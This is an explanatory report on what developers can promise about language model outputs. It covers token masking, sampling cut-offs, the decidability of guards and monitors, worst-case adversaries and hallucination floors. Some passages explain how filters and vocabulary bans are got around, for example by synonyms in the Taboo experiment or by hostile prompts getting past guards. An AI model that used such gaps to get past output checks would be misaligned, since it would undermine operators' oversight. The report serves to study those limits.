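# Guarantees and Measured Reliability in Language Models

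## What it means to promise something about generated text

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write by randomly choosing one small piece of text at a time according to those probabilities, so the same question can get two different answers. This makes it hard to promise anything about what a chatbot will write. A developer who wants to assure customers that the chatbot won't invent a court case or explain how to make a poison can usually offer an error rate, which is the share of replies to test prompts that broke the rule. Proofs that no reply can break the rule are much rarer, and people disagree about how much that matters.

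In this report, a rule specifies which outputs a system must not produce. The error rate, p, is the probability that an output breaks the rule when prompts come from a stated source. A formal guarantee is a proof that the rule holds in every case covered by the proof's assumptions. A statistical guarantee is a proof that the probability of failure stays below a stated level, given assumptions about how the data arise. Measured reliability is an error rate estimated from trials, with no proof about untested conditions.

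### A model with three words

Suppose a model can write only three words, "good", "fine" and "bad", and a rule forbids "bad". (Real models have many thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words.) Someone asks the model how a film was. The model computes a score for each word, which can be positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. Say this gives 0.600 for "good", 0.399 for "fine" and 0.001 for "bad".

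The program then samples a word, which means picking one at random with those odds. For a longer reply, it appends the word to the text, runs the network again and samples the next one. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability of a whole reply as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. For a one-word reply, this is just the probability of that word, so "bad" comes up about once in a thousand replies.

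Tuning is any training after the first stage that shifts probability toward wanted outputs, either by showing the model good examples or by rewarding good replies. It changes the network's internal numbers, which changes the scores. If tuning lowers the score of "bad" by 4.6, the probability of "bad" falls about a hundredfold, because e to the power 4.6 is about 100. Lowering the score by another 4.6 cuts the probability about a hundredfold again. But e raised to any finite power is positive, so tuning never reduces the probability to zero.

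With a hard mask, the program instead overwrites the score of "bad" with minus infinity just before sampling. Softmax turns that score into a probability of exactly zero, and the other two words share all the probability.

| Word | Original | After tuning | With a hard mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0.6000 | 0.6006 | 0.6006 |
| fine | 0.3990 | 0.3994 | 0.3994 |
| bad | 0.0010 | 0.00001 | 0 |

The last two columns are almost the same, but of the two models, only the tuned one can produce "bad". A tester who drew 1,000 words from it would see no "bad" 99 times in 100, and so could hardly tell it from the masked model.

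Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, use nearly this example, including the forbidden token "bad". They point out that standard fine-tuning never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so methods that rely on fine-tuning alone can't fully eliminate any sequence. The mask can, but it acts only when the forbidden word might come up, and by then the preceding words may already lead to it. In their example, masking the word "malaria" doesn't stop the model from writing the lead-up about mosquitoes, and it then has to end the sentence some other way.

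Discarding replies that contain a banned word and masking the word both enforce the ban, but only discarding keeps the permitted replies in their original proportions. Suppose every reply has two words, half open with "good" and half with "fine", and "bad" follows "fine" half the time but almost never follows "good". If the developer discards every reply that contains "bad", about two thirds of the remaining replies open with "good". If the developer masks "bad" instead, only half do.

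OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes an attempt to make models return data in exactly the layout a developer specifies. Training alone brought a new model to 93 percent on the company's benchmark. At each generation step, the engineers then masked every token that would break the layout, and the score rose to 100 percent.

### Why "never" fails, and how little that settles

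A developer who samples directly from a softmax language model can't truthfully promise that it will never produce a given sentence. Softmax gives every token a positive probability, and a product of positive numbers is positive, so every string has some chance of being generated, however false or vile it is. (This holds in exact arithmetic; a computer that rounds can turn a very small number into zero.) *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) observes that even a way of splitting words into tokens that never occurs in training text gets a positive probability.

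Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, apply the argument to hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. They say a model will hallucinate with positive probability, but that hallucinations will be rare if this probability is small. A positive probability could be one in a thousand or 10⁻³⁰. A service that writes a billion replies a day would hallucinate a million times a day at the higher rate. At the lower rate, it would run for around three billion billion years, on average, before its first hallucination. The argument applies equally to both rates, so anyone who uses it to show that chatbots are unreliable also needs separate evidence of how often they hallucinate.

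It also assumes that the program samples from the unmodified softmax probabilities, but many programs use cut-off sampling, which discards unlikely tokens first. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the common versions. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and gives all others a probability of exactly zero, as *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) states. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. Min-p keeps every token that has at least a chosen fraction of the top token's probability, and epsilon sampling keeps those above a fixed probability.

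In the three-word model, keeping only the top two words removes "bad" as completely as the mask did, but only for this prompt. If someone asks for the opposite of "good", "bad" is the most likely word and the cut-off keeps it. A cut-off removes whatever words are unlikely at that moment, whether or not the rule forbids them.

Length limits change the premise too. A program that stops after 500 tokens gives zero probability to every longer reply, which leaves a finite number of possible replies. The limit does not rule out the single token "bad", but it does affect which proofs apply. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, for instance, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove limits on filters for a generator that can produce every finite string, and note that their theorem does not cover generators with a length limit.

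Outside filters, or guards, are programs that inspect an output before use and block or pass it. In the simplest arrangement, which Kim and colleagues build on, the system draws a reply, checks it, and draws again until one passes. At an error rate of 0.001, this discards one draft in a thousand. The model still gives "bad" a probability of 0.001, but the probability that the product outputs it is zero. So a developer who says "never" has to specify whether that applies to the network, the network with its sampling method, or the whole product.

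### Four promises about one chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot must not recommend more than the maximum dose on the label. The company might promise that the chatbot will never do so. It might promise at most one failure in 10,000 replies to ordinary customers, or at most one in 10,000 whatever anybody types. Or it might say that the chatbot hasn't failed yet. These claims need quite different evidence, though in a sales meeting they can sound like one claim made with more or less confidence.

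A promise that something will never happen requires a proof that covers every prompt and every random draw. The proof also has to list its assumptions, for example that replies reach customers only through a guard, that the guard finds every dose in the text, and that the guard's table of maximum doses is right. Testing can't replace the proof, as the 1,000 draws from the tuned model showed.

A rate on ordinary prompts is an average-case claim, and supporting it takes statistics. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, borrows the requirements from traditional software engineering. The tester needs a definition of failure, a trustworthy way to recognise one, and an operational profile, which describes what the intended users ask and how often. In the simplest case, the tester runs prompts drawn independently from that profile on a fixed version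 of the system and reports the result with a confidence interval.

The overall failure rate depends heavily on the profile. Suppose a chatbot fails once in 100 questions about children's doses and once in 100,000 questions about anything else. If one question in 100 is about children's doses, the overall rate is about one in 9,000. If the same chatbot is used at a children's clinic, where half the questions are about children's doses, the rate is about one in 200.

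Counting known defects is no substitute for measuring the failure rate. Zhao cites a classic study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Fixing a hundred of those faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

A promise that a failure rate holds on any prompt is a worst-case claim. An average rate can't support it, because the user picks the prompt. The word "bad" had a probability of 0.001 after a question about a film, but it might be close to 1 after a request to repeat the word. Amer and colleagues give a lower bound on the expected loss. If a share α of uses comes from an adversary, who gets a forbidden output past the guard with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at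 least α × σ × λ, whatever the average error on ordinary traffic. If one use in a thousand is hostile and half of those succeed, one use in 2,000 ends in failure, which is already five times the rate the pharmacy promised.

To back the worst-case promise, the company needs a bound that holds for each prompt separately. Nazeri and colleagues compute bounds for one fixed prompt at a time, and nobody can work through all possible prompts that way. The company's argument has to rest on something that doesn't depend on the prompt, such as a guard on the output. Hired attackers can disprove the promise by finding a prompt that breaks it, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the promise holds.

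A log is enough to show that a model has not yet made a given error. If the trials were independent, the log is also evidence that the error is rare, though weaker evidence than people tend to think. After 1,000 replies without an error, the standard exact 99 percent confidence interval still allows an error rate of about one in 190. The record also applies only to the settings that produced it. When Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model repeatedly on one prompt, they saw no harmful outputs at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. (Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often.) Tests that run each prompt only a few times also hide differences between models. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that models with similar benchmark scores differed up to twofold in how often they failed when the same prompts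 were run many times.

### Rules about symbols and rules about meaning

All four promises are easier to keep when the rule concerns low-level properties, which a program can check by looking at the symbols. Examples include whether a reply contains a certain phrase or follows a data format. High-level properties, such as being truthful or harmless, depend on what the text means, which someone or something has to judge.

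In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using any of the words on a forbidden list. *Don't Say It!* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models play the game with the logits of the forbidden words, and of other words on the same stems, set to minus infinity. The models can't produce those words, so they get the idea across with synonyms and roundabout phrases. If a company tries to ban a topic by banning its vocabulary, the low-level rule against the words can therefore hold perfectly while the high-level rule against the topic fails. Masking by stem also sometimes blocks innocent words that share a root with a forbidden one.

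OpenAI's format guarantee has the same limit, since a reply can match the required layout exactly and still contain an arithmetic mistake. The company's current documentation, *Structured Outputs*, also still lists exceptions to the layout guarantee. The model may refuse the request, or the reply may hit the length limit before it is complete.

The measured error rate for a high-level rule reflects the judge's mistakes as well as the model's. Nazeri and colleagues allow the judge of harm to be a list of banned tokens, a trained classifier or a human moderator, and these could easily give three different error rates for the same model. "Harmful in one reply out of 10,000" is shorthand for "this judge flagged one in 10,000". For some rules about meaning, no program can judge every possible output correctly. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend replacing "never X", when X is defined by meaning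 or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated use and adversary.

### Whether a rate is enough

Some people think that tolerating an error rate isn't good enough where failures do harm. Carchidi, in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*, complains that the AI industry has lowered its standards by releasing products without "performance guarantees", meaning enough reliability to run a product for its advertised purpose without regular human oversight. Car engines are reliable enough that drivers don't think about the explosions under the hood. The essay's AI example is a set of block-stacking puzzles. Carchidi's *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, solved 97.8 percent of the standard puzzles but only 23.63 percent of those that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, an older planning program that follows explicit rules,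 solved every puzzle in both sets. The scores are old now, but the worry is that any good score may not hold on problems harder than those in the test. Others want stronger guarantees than Carchidi does. The physicist Max Tegmark, in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, wants harm to be impossible under the laws of physics, since a superintelligent adversary would find any gap. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sketches a research programme with a similar aim: a mathematical model of the world, a precise specification of safety, and a verifier that checks the system against both.

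The opposing view is that a low enough error rate is all that any engineering offers. Jet engines do fail, but rarely enough that airlines fly them. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, expects AI to become safe the way turbojets, cars and airplanes did, through "iterative refinement". Zhao explains that IEC 61508, a standard for safety equipment, uses the probability that a safety system can't do its job when called on. Carchidi's car engine arguably fits this view too, since its guarantee is a very good record and not a proof. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove that for some standards of correctness every language model errs on infinitely many inputs, but that enough good training data, with some knowledge of how long inputs tend to be, can push the probability of meeting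 such an input arbitrarily close to zero. On their account, the probability is what matters in practice. LeCun grants that getting AI safety slightly wrong "may hurt some people", as cars and airplanes have.

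## State the rule precisely and ask whether any program can enforce it

If a program can enforce a company's rule exactly, the company doesn't have to accept an error rate. Whether a program can do this depends a lot on how the rule is worded. A very simple program is enough for some rules, but for others, mathematicians have proved that no program can get every case right.

The pharmacy with the chatbot could forbid any reply in which "paracetamol" comes within ten words of a figure above 4,000 milligrams, or it could forbid any reply that leads a customer to take too much paracetamol. The second wording is closer to what the pharmacy cares about, but only the first defines exactly which texts are forbidden. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives a reason to fix the wording in advance. If people decide what a system was supposed to do only after seeing the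 results, they can call almost any harm a violation, and nobody can test whether the system complied.

### When an exact guard exists

Amer and colleagues treat a rule as a set of forbidden strings, which are finite sequences of characters. Their generator is a program that produces an output from a prompt and a seed, which fixes the random choices. A guard receives both the prompt and the output, and always halts with a verdict. It is sound if it blocks every forbidden output, permissive if it passes every permitted one, and exact if it does both. Soundness alone is easy to achieve by blocking everything, as is permissiveness alone by passing everything.

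Their theorem assumes that every finite string is a possible output for some prompt and seed. A softmax model with no cut-off and no length limit roughly meets this condition. Then an exact guard exists if and only if the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always halts and correctly determines whether a given string breaks the rule.

If such an algorithm exists, the company can use it as the guard, which proves one direction. For the other direction, suppose someone has an exact guard and wants to know whether a certain string is forbidden. The guard is guaranteed to be right only about outputs the generator could give to the prompt, so they first need a prompt that can produce the string. They run the generator on every pair of prompt and seed, in a fixed order, until it outputs the string. The search always ends because every string is a possible output. They then give the guard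 that prompt and the string, and take its verdict as the answer. This procedure always halts with the right answer, so the rule is decidable.

If a rule is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes, because a programmer could turn a guard with only finitely many into a perfect one by listing them and reversing each verdict. A sound guard for such a rule has to block infinitely many permitted outputs, and a permissive one has to let infinitely many forbidden outputs through. This holds even if the guard is a language model. Randomising the guard doesn't help either, since Amer and colleagues prove that every randomised guard is wrong at least half the time on some output.

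### Four rules

So the thing to examine is the rule. Amer and colleagues work through four kinds, starting with bans on phrasings. A finite automaton, which is a simple program that reads a text once from left to right with a fixed amount of memory, can check for any finite list of phrases. It can also handle some context, such as a ban on one word unless another comes straight after it. Rules about correctly nested brackets need more memory but are still decidable. The pharmacy's first wording is a ban of this kind, so it has an exact guard. (The guard will pass a recommendation of nine 500-milligram tablets, which is a fault in the rule and not in the guard.)

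The next rule forbids false sentences of arithmetic, which are statements about whole numbers that use addition, multiplication, comparison and phrases like "for every number". Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 implies that no program can list all the true sentences of arithmetic and no false ones. A program with an exact guard could produce that list by checking every sentence and keeping the ones that pass, so no exact guard exists. Some rules about truth are still decidable. For example, an algorithm can sort true sentences from false ones if they use addition but not multiplication. A generator can also produce only true sentences of full arithmetic, as long as it leaves out infinitely many other true ones.

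The third rule forbids programs that perform a harmful action, which matters for models that write code. No guard can enforce this rule perfectly by reading a program's text, because doing so would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. (If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies the algorithm to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts.) For any program M, we can write a longer program that runs M without any visible action and then, if M finishes, deletes the company's files. The longer program is harmful exactly when M halts, so a guard that could correctly classify all such programs from their text could also determine whether any program halts.

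Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this result from deleting files to any rule that judges programs only by what they do, provided that some programs obey the rule and others break it. Rice's version covered the results that programs return, but a program can do damage without returning anything, so Amer and colleagues prove a version for actions. Their proof takes an idle program, which never does anything visible, and a second program, q, chosen so that the rule permits one and forbids the other. It then constructs a new program that silently runs M and, if M halts, behaves like q. The new program has the same status under the rule as q if M halts, and the same status as the idle program if M doesn't. Anyone who could tell whether any given program obeys the rule could therefore solve the halting problem.

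Rice's theorem doesn't cover rules about a program's text, such as a ban on including the delete command. It also doesn't cover rules with a time limit, such as a ban on deleting files within the first thousand steps. A guard can enforce that ban by running the program for a thousand steps in a sandbox.

Without a time limit, running a harmful program for long enough will reveal the harm, but no amount of running can confirm the safety of every safe program. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when the paper appeared in November 2026, says there is no such number, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran it up to 2,000,004 and the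 safe stayed shut, but that proves nothing about the next even number. A similar program, which tested the false conjecture that every square is below one million, opened the safe at step 1,001.

The last rule forbids messages that lead a recipient to a harmful action. Amer and colleagues imagine a recipient with unlimited time and memory who carries out any program in a message exactly as written. A message to this recipient is harmful exactly when its program is harmful, so the rule is undecidable. They add that this is not a theorem about persuasion, and that a software agent doesn't fit the description just because it reads documents and acts on them. The pharmacy's second wording is about real customers, so the theorem doesn't prove it undecidable. The more basic problem is that nobody can write down which texts would lead which customers to take too much.

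### Why a monitor can stop an action that no guard can predict

A guard checks a program before it runs, while a monitor checks each action as the program runs and can stop it just before it happens. Suppose the rule is that no program may delete a customer's file. The monitor compares each attempted action with a list of forbidden ones and stops the program if it finds a match. It enforces the rule exactly, because it stops every deletion and never interrupts a program that doesn't attempt one. But by Rice's theorem, no guard can always tell from a program's text whether it will delete a customer's file.

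The two results are compatible because the guard and the monitor need different information. Before the guard can approve the program that runs M and then deletes the files, it must determine whether M ever halts. The monitor doesn't need to determine this, because if M runs forever, the program never attempts the deletion, and if M halts, the monitor detects the attempt and blocks it.

This works only if someone lists the harmful actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. Amer and colleagues' general theorem about monitors mirrors the one about guards: an exact monitor exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a finite sequence of actions breaks the rule. That condition fails if the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. For example, if the rule forbids sending anybody a false sentence of arithmetic, the monitor has to decide whether the text is false before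 allowing the "send" action, which is the same problem as the guard's. If the recipient is a machine, though, a monitor on that machine can still stop any harmful action the message leads to.

Monitors that can only stop programs also can't enforce duties, such as a duty to answer every customer eventually. A program that has left a customer waiting for an hour might be about to reply. Pérez-Acle proves that for duties like this, which have no deadline, no system of machine-checkable evidence can confirm every program that complies or every program that doesn't.

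### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The guard theorem is about programs that check a model's output. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli make a related argument about the model itself in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They treat a model as a computable function from questions to answers, and a ground truth as a function that gives the one correct answer to each question. They prove that for every computable model, whatever its architecture and however long it is trained, there is a computable ground truth for which the model gives wrong answers to infinitely many questions.

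The proof is by diagonalisation. We list all possible questions in order, and the versions of the model in order of how much training they have had. We then choose a correct answer to the nth question that differs from the answers of versions 1 to n. Version 5, for example, is then wrong about the fifth question and every later one.

The proof is valid, but it uses a very odd ground truth, in which the correct answers are chosen to differ from the model's. Every version of the model therefore gets at most finitely many questions right. Xu and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination in the real world, because their formal world is part of the real one. That conclusion follows only if the model has to serve as a general problem solver that can handle every computable ground truth. A chatbot that only reports maximum doses from a table of 500 medicines has only one ground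 truth to match, the table, and the theorem gives no reason to expect it to make a single mistake.

Xu and colleagues do name some tasks where the limit is concrete. A model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question can't list every string of n letters made from a and b, because there are 2ⁿ of them, which is more than 10³⁰ when n = 100. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that get help from databases, search engines or calculators. The exemption is surprisingly generous, since a model with a calculator is still a computable function and would be wrong on some other ground truth. But it fits how people use these systems, because the facts in a database don't change to make the model wrong.

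Suzuki and colleagues strengthen the theorem by finding a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. They still hold that the errors can be rare. Suppose, for example, that users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong about every question after the twentieth is wrong about infinitely many questions, but its users run into an error only about once in a million questions.

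The proof that training can reach rates like that uses a program called a rote memoriser, which stores every question and answer in its training data and returns an empty reply to anything else. With enough correct examples from the same source as the users' questions, a developer can make questions it hasn't stored as rare as they like, whatever the ground truth is. A developer who knows roughly how long the questions tend to be can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

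That number can be absurd. With an alphabet of 27 characters there are more than 10²⁸ possible questions of up to 20 characters, and their bound asks for more examples than that. They say openly that the memoriser is a device for the proof, and they show that no method can do much better without some assumption about how language works. Their result is enough to show that diagonalisation can't explain why a chatbot hallucinates as often as it does. It doesn't show that any existing chatbot hallucinates rarely, and it doesn't help if the questions come from someone who is hunting for mistakes. (Kalai and Vempala's lower bound on hallucination does concern the rate, and rests on a different argument.)

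Amer and colleagues make the matching point about guards. For any probability distribution over outputs and any δ > 0, some finite set of outputs has a total probability of more than 1 − δ. A guard that passes the permitted outputs in this set and blocks everything else never lets a forbidden output through, and it blocks a permitted one with probability less than δ. Such a guard exists even for an undecidable rule, so the theorem about infinitely many mistakes doesn't imply a high error rate. But the finite-set argument doesn't show how to build the guard. That requires knowing which outputs in the set are permitted, and for an undecidable rule no single algorithm can work that out for every finite set.

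### What limits on length and running time change

The guard theorem doesn't apply to chatbots with a length limit. They have finitely many possible outputs, so in principle a guard could look each one up in a table of correct verdicts. Amer and colleagues accept that an exact guard therefore exists for every generator with a length limit, whatever the rule.

The existence of such a table helps less than it may seem. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that always writes 500 tokens has more than 10²³⁴⁹ possible replies, so nobody can store the table. Nobody knows how to fill it in, either. The Goldbach program is only a few lines long and fits within any realistic limit. Its correct entry is either "pass" or "block", so a table with the correct entry exists, but nobody knows which entry is correct because Goldbach's conjecture is unsolved. For an undecidable rule, no algorithm can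 take any length limit and produce the exact guard for it. A particular bounded system may still have an exact guard that takes little compute, but finding out requires examining that system and the rule.

Limits on running time are more useful, because a guard can then compute the verdict. If programs may run for at most T steps, the guard can run each one for T steps and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no guard that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case. The proof uses a program that runs the guard on its own code and then does the opposite of what the guard predicts. It opens the safe if the guard clears it and does nothing otherwise, so any guard that answers well before the T steps are up is wrong about it. Pérez-Acle built such a program for each of eight guards, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. The guard that ran the program for the full time was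 right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time.

A guard is unlikely to encounter programs like these by chance. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed only two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. Random strings of instructions aren't much like the code that language models write, so these percentages don't apply to coding agents. But they show that a provably fallible check can still be right almost all the time on programs that nobody designed to fool it.

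### Claims that nobody can certify alignment

Some recent papers go further and argue that nobody can certify that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it acts as people intend. The arguments vary in quality, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for a fixed, restricted product.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply Rice's theorem to conclude that no algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary AI model is aligned. This result concerns methods that must work on every model, and a company that wants to certify one model doesn't need such a method. Melo and colleagues recommend that developers build systems out of operations they have already proved aligned and guarantee that the systems always halt.

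Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that this only moves the problem. Exhaustive search can decide whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but no algorithm can certify safety across all possible finite systems. This matters for a system that keeps rewriting itself, because it could become any of them. Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for some kinds of self-modification, no algorithm can tell for every program whether its next rewrite will preserve its safety status.

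These results depend on open-ended self-modification. A chatbot whose weights stay the same between releases doesn't rewrite itself, and its developer can check each new version before release. Gumbau Mezquita objects that a system can act between a change and the next check, but this is a danger only if the new version starts work before the check is finished. The stronger objection is that checking even one fixed system can take too much computation in the worst case, just as no computer could go through all of the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess, though their number is finite. But the worst case covers every rule that someone could write in a very expressive logical language, and a company can choose a rule that is easier to check.

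In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no procedure can run in a reasonable time while never certifying a misaligned system and never rejecting an aligned one. Half of the argument is about evidence, which a toy system can illustrate. The system takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input in that gap can't tell them apart. Any n tests leave an untested gap of at least 1/(n + 1) somewhere between 0 and 1.

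This is right about a tester who can only send inputs and look at outputs, which is the position of most customers. The developer of the toy system can read the threshold in the code. Reading a real neural network is much harder, and there Agarwal relies on a different result, that checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-complete. (Most researchers believe that no fast method can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem.) For systems that can carry out any computation, Agarwal uses Rice's theorem, but concedes that deployed language models, with their fixed context windows and finite precision, aren't in that class. For one fixed model, that leaves only the NP-completeness result, which is about the hardest networks and doesn't show that this model is one of them. Agarwal also lists tools that do verify particular networks over limited ranges of inputs.

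The weakest argument is in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025). Vassilev, who works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, extends Gödel's theorem to guardrails and concludes that some harmful prompts will evade any policy. The proof shows that for large n, a checker can't prove the sentence "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", where x is a forbidden prompt, even when the sentence is true. But the sentence is about how short a program that generates the prompt can be, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that.

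Suppose, for example, that the policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb". There are infinitely many such prompts, as the proof requires, and no checker can prove the sentence about program length for large n, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. Vassilev's extension to finite context windows has the same gap. It also has a second one, because in one of its two cases the sentence is false, and the proof counts the checker's failure to verify it as a limitation. Plenty of evidence, a good deal of which Vassilev cites, shows that clever wording gets past real guardrails, but this theorem doesn't explain why.

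Großmann claims only that nobody can reliably guarantee alignment "across open-ended deployment conditions", and grants that the worst-case theorems don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. The claim is plausible, but it leaves open whether a given product is restricted enough to verify.

According to Pérez-Acle's test, the impossibility theorem applies to programs that an AI system writes if three conditions hold. The system can submit programs in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time; the rule concerns what the programs do rather than how they are written; and a machine must be able to check the evidence for every verdict. The pharmacy's chatbot does not meet the first condition because it writes advice, not programs. A coding agent with a ten-minute timeout does not meet it either, although checking its programs in advance may take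 about as long as running them. If the agent's programs can run indefinitely and the rule is that they must never delete a customer's file, all three conditions hold. No checker can then clear every safe program the agent might write, but the company can still put a monitor on the delete command.

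## Work out how low the error rate can go

The computability theorems don't determine the error rate, since a model can give infinitely many wrong answers and its users may still almost never see one. For some kinds of fact, though, statistical results set a minimum hallucination rate for a typical base model, and the developer can estimate that minimum by counting how often each fact appears in the training data. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text.

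### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala study facts that follow no pattern and so can't be worked out from other facts, such as a stranger's birthday or what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday. They make the model's task easier by assuming that each training document states at most one such fact, everything in the documents is true, and the world never changes. An unknown probability distribution describes how often people write about each fact. Statements with positive probability (the distribution's support) count as facts, and all other plausible statements count as hallucinations. The training data are n independent draws from the distribution.

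The draws will usually miss some facts. The missing mass is the total probability of those facts, which is the chance that the next fact drawn isn't in the training data. The developer can't calculate it without knowing the distribution, but can estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once and dividing by n, the number of draws. This method goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose the training data contain ten statements about birthdays. Five give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two come from the obituaries of two people who appear nowhere else. Two of the ten statements are one-offs, so the estimate is 20 percent. If you remove one of the ten at random, the other nine will be missing its fact only if the statement was a one-off, which has a probability of 20 percent. So a fresh statement from the same source should have roughly a 20 percent chance of being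 new. Ten statements give a very rough estimate, but its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of statements.

### Why a calibrated model has to make things up

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Kalai and Vempala adapt the idea to language models. If a model is calibrated, the group of statements that it produces with a probability of about one in a million each also has an average probability of about one in a million in real text, and the same holds for every other probability. To measure miscalibration, they replace each statement's probability in real text with the average for its group, add up the absolute differences from the model's probabilities, and halve the total, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

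Calibration is a weak requirement. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated but useless, and so is a model that produces every plausible statement equally often. Older models that predicted each word from the previous two were also well calibrated about words, but they wrote mostly gibberish, so Kalai and Vempala define calibration over the facts in a text instead.

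*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Pretraining minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to real text. Suppose the model gives its likelier statements more total probability than they have in real text. Scaling all their probabilities down a little would then reduce the loss, so the loss can be at a minimum only when the two totals match.

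A calibrated model therefore has a problem with unseen facts. If the missing mass is 20 percent, it has to give about 20 percent of its probability to birthdays that aren't in the training data. But nothing in the data shows which of 365 dates is right for a person who isn't mentioned there, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates. In its simplest form, Kalai and Vempala's theorem states that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

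hallucination rate ≥ one-off rate − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts ÷ number of possible hallucinations) − 7/√n.

The last term covers the error in the estimate and is tiny for large n. The term with 300 in it allows for lucky guesses. It is negligible for facts about someone's lunch, because false combinations of person, food, place and time vastly outnumber true ones. For birthdays, there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one, so the term is 300/364, or about 0.82, which makes the bound uninformative.

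Kalai and colleagues prove a sharper version that does work for birthdays. It also allows for prompts, and for training data in which people sometimes say "I don't know". In their example, 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, and they conclude that a base model should hallucinate on at least 20 percent of birthdays. The exact bound is

error rate ≥ one-off rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − miscalibration,

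where N is the number of training examples and the miscalibration term is a simpler measure than Kalai and Vempala's. With 100 million examples and perfect calibration, this gives a floor of 18 percent. With one million, it gives only 8 percent, because the correction for chance is larger. They also construct a calibrated model that, with 100 million examples, errs at most 20.1 percent of the time, so nobody could prove a much higher floor.

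The floor is much lower for some other kinds of fact. The capitals of most countries appear many times in any large collection of text, so their one-off rate is about zero and the theorem doesn't predict errors. Sums follow rules, so a model can get new ones right. Book and paper titles also tend to appear several times, since authors want people to find them. Made-up references are among the best-known hallucinations, but this theorem doesn't explain them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

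The argument depends most on the assumption that all unseen statements look equally likely to be true. If somebody eats the same lunch at the same café every day, a model can learn the habit and guess well, which lowers the minimum error rate. Kalai and Vempala concede that the messiness of the real world might lower it in other ways too.

### Telling true statements from false ones

Birthdays are one case of a more general result. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the easier-looking task of judging whether a given statement is valid. They set a test in which half the items are valid statements drawn from real text and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can take the test: it accepts a statement if it would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

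error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ.

The error rate is the probability that the model writes an error, and the misclassification rate is the share of the test that it gets wrong. |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their total probability in real text.

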